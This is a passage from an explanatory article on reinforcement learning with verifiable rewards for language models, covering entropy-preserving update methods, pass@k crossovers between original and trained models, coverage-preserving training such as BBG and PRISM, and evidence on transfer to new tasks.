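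Most newer remedies change the updates instead of rewarding entropy everywhere. "Clip-higher" lets an update raise a token's probability by up to 28%, instead of PPO's usual 20%. This gives rare tokens more room, because under the usual limit a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one of 0.9 is practically unrestricted. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a few randomly chosen tokens with high covariance, and their KL-Cov penalises large changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Each method affects at most 2 tokens in 1,000. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on maths problems.

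| Test | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, average of seven benchmarks | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| 32B model, average of seven benchmarks | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| 32B model, AIME 2024 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| 32B model, AMC | 69.7 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 74.5 |

AIME and AMC are American maths competitions. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where a model is most likely to need an approach it seldom uses. But these scores measure how often a single answer is correct, so they support the claim that entropy helps training find better solutions, but not the claim that the finished model keeps several solutions to a problem.

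*Reasoning with Exploration* adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage but treats the term as a constant when computing the gradient. Positions where the model is uncertain therefore count for more, but the term doesn't directly push the model toward senseless tokens. Taricco warns that this method can still fail if the model is uncertain only about formatting.

### Can the original model solve more problems?

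To find out what a model can solve with many tries, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

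| Attempts | Original model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 51% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossover in maths, code and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

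A model that makes enough attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems in one set. Of the 25 problems it had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the original's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind at large k, so adding randomness after training evidently doesn't restore the lost solutions.

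They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but teaches it no fundamentally new reasoning. Later papers dispute this conclusion, and some also dispute the crossover.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the usual training goes on too long, mostly on problems that the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight answers right, its success rate is probably around 1/8, which makes its pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it does concentrate the model's probability. On two benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

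Some problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more problems stopped being solvable. A fall in the total number of solvable problems therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks.

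Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questions how crossovers are measured. Most tests limit the length of an answer and count unfinished ones as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one original model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for its trained version. Changing only this limit made the crossover appear or disappear. None of nine public models tested at ordinary limits showed a crossover that survived a correction for multiple tests.

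Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original models at between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss. In a separate experiment with up to 4,096 attempts, models trained with four versions of GRPO all fell behind a 1.5-billion-parameter original after about 200 attempts.

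The losses in Yang's experiments came from a small minority of problems. The original model solved two problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Performance on hard problems improved on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the original model could solve, the trained model kept repeating a wrong answer. It usually still failed when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that training does harm where a model can produce a correct solution but more often produces something else.

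Theory gives a reason to expect some losses. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as shifting probability among strategies that many problems share. If each strategy suits different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one problem. A crossover occurs only when success falls on the hardest problems, so the theorem does not rule out a rise in coverage.

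The latest results are mixed. Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 early in the training of a trillion-parameter model. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reported that a billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its coverage in 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge before RLVR, which explains the initial 94.5% better than it explains the increase. The same month, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported that a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. RLVR can clearly narrow the range of problems a model solves, but the effect is often small and isn't inevitable.

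### Search at test time

Keeping rare solutions is useful only if somebody can recognise them. Suppose a model gives the right answer 11% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With 100 attempts and a reliable checker, it will almost certainly succeed. Without a checker, a majority vote will nearly always pick the wrong answer. Variety is therefore most valuable for code with good tests and for proofs that a computer can verify.

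Chen and colleagues designed a method to preserve coverage, Bayesian boundary gating (BBG). It uses the eight samples to estimate how much more a problem could add to pass@k, and skips problems that can add almost nothing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of maths problems, and tested it on MATH's held-out problems and three other benchmarks. The table compares BBG with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method.

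| Benchmark | Pass@1, original / BBG | Pass@256, original | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the improvement in single answers without losing coverage, and this carried over to maths problems from other sources. The large gain on AIME is 19 problems instead of 16. BBG also gives less weight to correct answers than REINFORCE does, so not all of its advantage comes from choosing the problems. Simply stopping after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 recovered much of the coverage that a related method had lost.

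Rewarding novelty can also improve both measures. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *ExTra* raised average pass@1 from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from 77.2% to 79.8%.

### A varied start for later training

The four-legged robot that learned to run in every direction adapted quickly because its starting policy was broad. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models. They collected correct solutions from several teacher models and, for each problem, chose four that differed as much as possible. They then trained a model to imitate these solutions while adding random noise to the vectors for a few special tokens in the prompt. The model learns to associate different noise with different solutions, so the noise acts much like the extra input z of a latent-conditioned policy.

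With 64 attempts, PRISM solved 79.0% of the MATH-500 problems and seven AIME 2024 problems, compared with 76.6% and three after ordinary imitation. A simpler method that adds noise without choosing varied solutions reached 78.2% and six, so choosing varied solutions added little on these tests.

On maths and code problems, reinforcement learning from the PRISM model preserved the variety of the sampled answers, while reinforcement learning from an ordinary starting point reduced it. This is the closest parallel to the robot experiment, although the reinforcement learning used the same kinds of problem as the training before it.

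Xu and colleagues also tested how the noise affects story writing. Adding it only at test time to a model trained without it made the stories more varied but lowered their quality from 43.7 to 40.5 on a 100-point scale. Switching the noise off in a model trained with it lowered quality from 51.0 to 45.4 and made the stories more alike.

Training on solutions from another source can also add options that RLVR doesn't find. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model trained to imitate a stronger one scored well above the original model at every number of attempts. Yang found the same for a model trained on worked examples, up to 4,096 attempts.

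### Transfer to different tasks

There is much less evidence that variety helps with new kinds of task. Most of these experiments train and test on the same kind of task, such as maths or code. A new set of competition problems is a fair test of whether a model has memorised its training data, but it is a weaker test of whether the model can adapt when its usual methods stop working, because the new problems are similar in kind to the old ones.

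Some gains don't carry over even to new problems of the same kind. In Chen and colleagues' main run, success on the training problems kept rising after the fifth pass, from 69% to 77%, while pass@1 on held-out problems of the same kind stayed near 72%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy also falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others, so measuring it on training prompts may exaggerate how much variety the model has lost elsewhere. The paper links a stronger entropy collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

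*No Model Required* (2026) did test a different ability, though it repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own text instead of using reinforcement learning. Filtering the text in each round kept it varied, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, still fell from 72.9% to about 65% after six rounds, the same as without the filter. A direct test for RLVR would train two models to the same pass@1, one with more varied solutions, and then give both a task on which their usual method fails.
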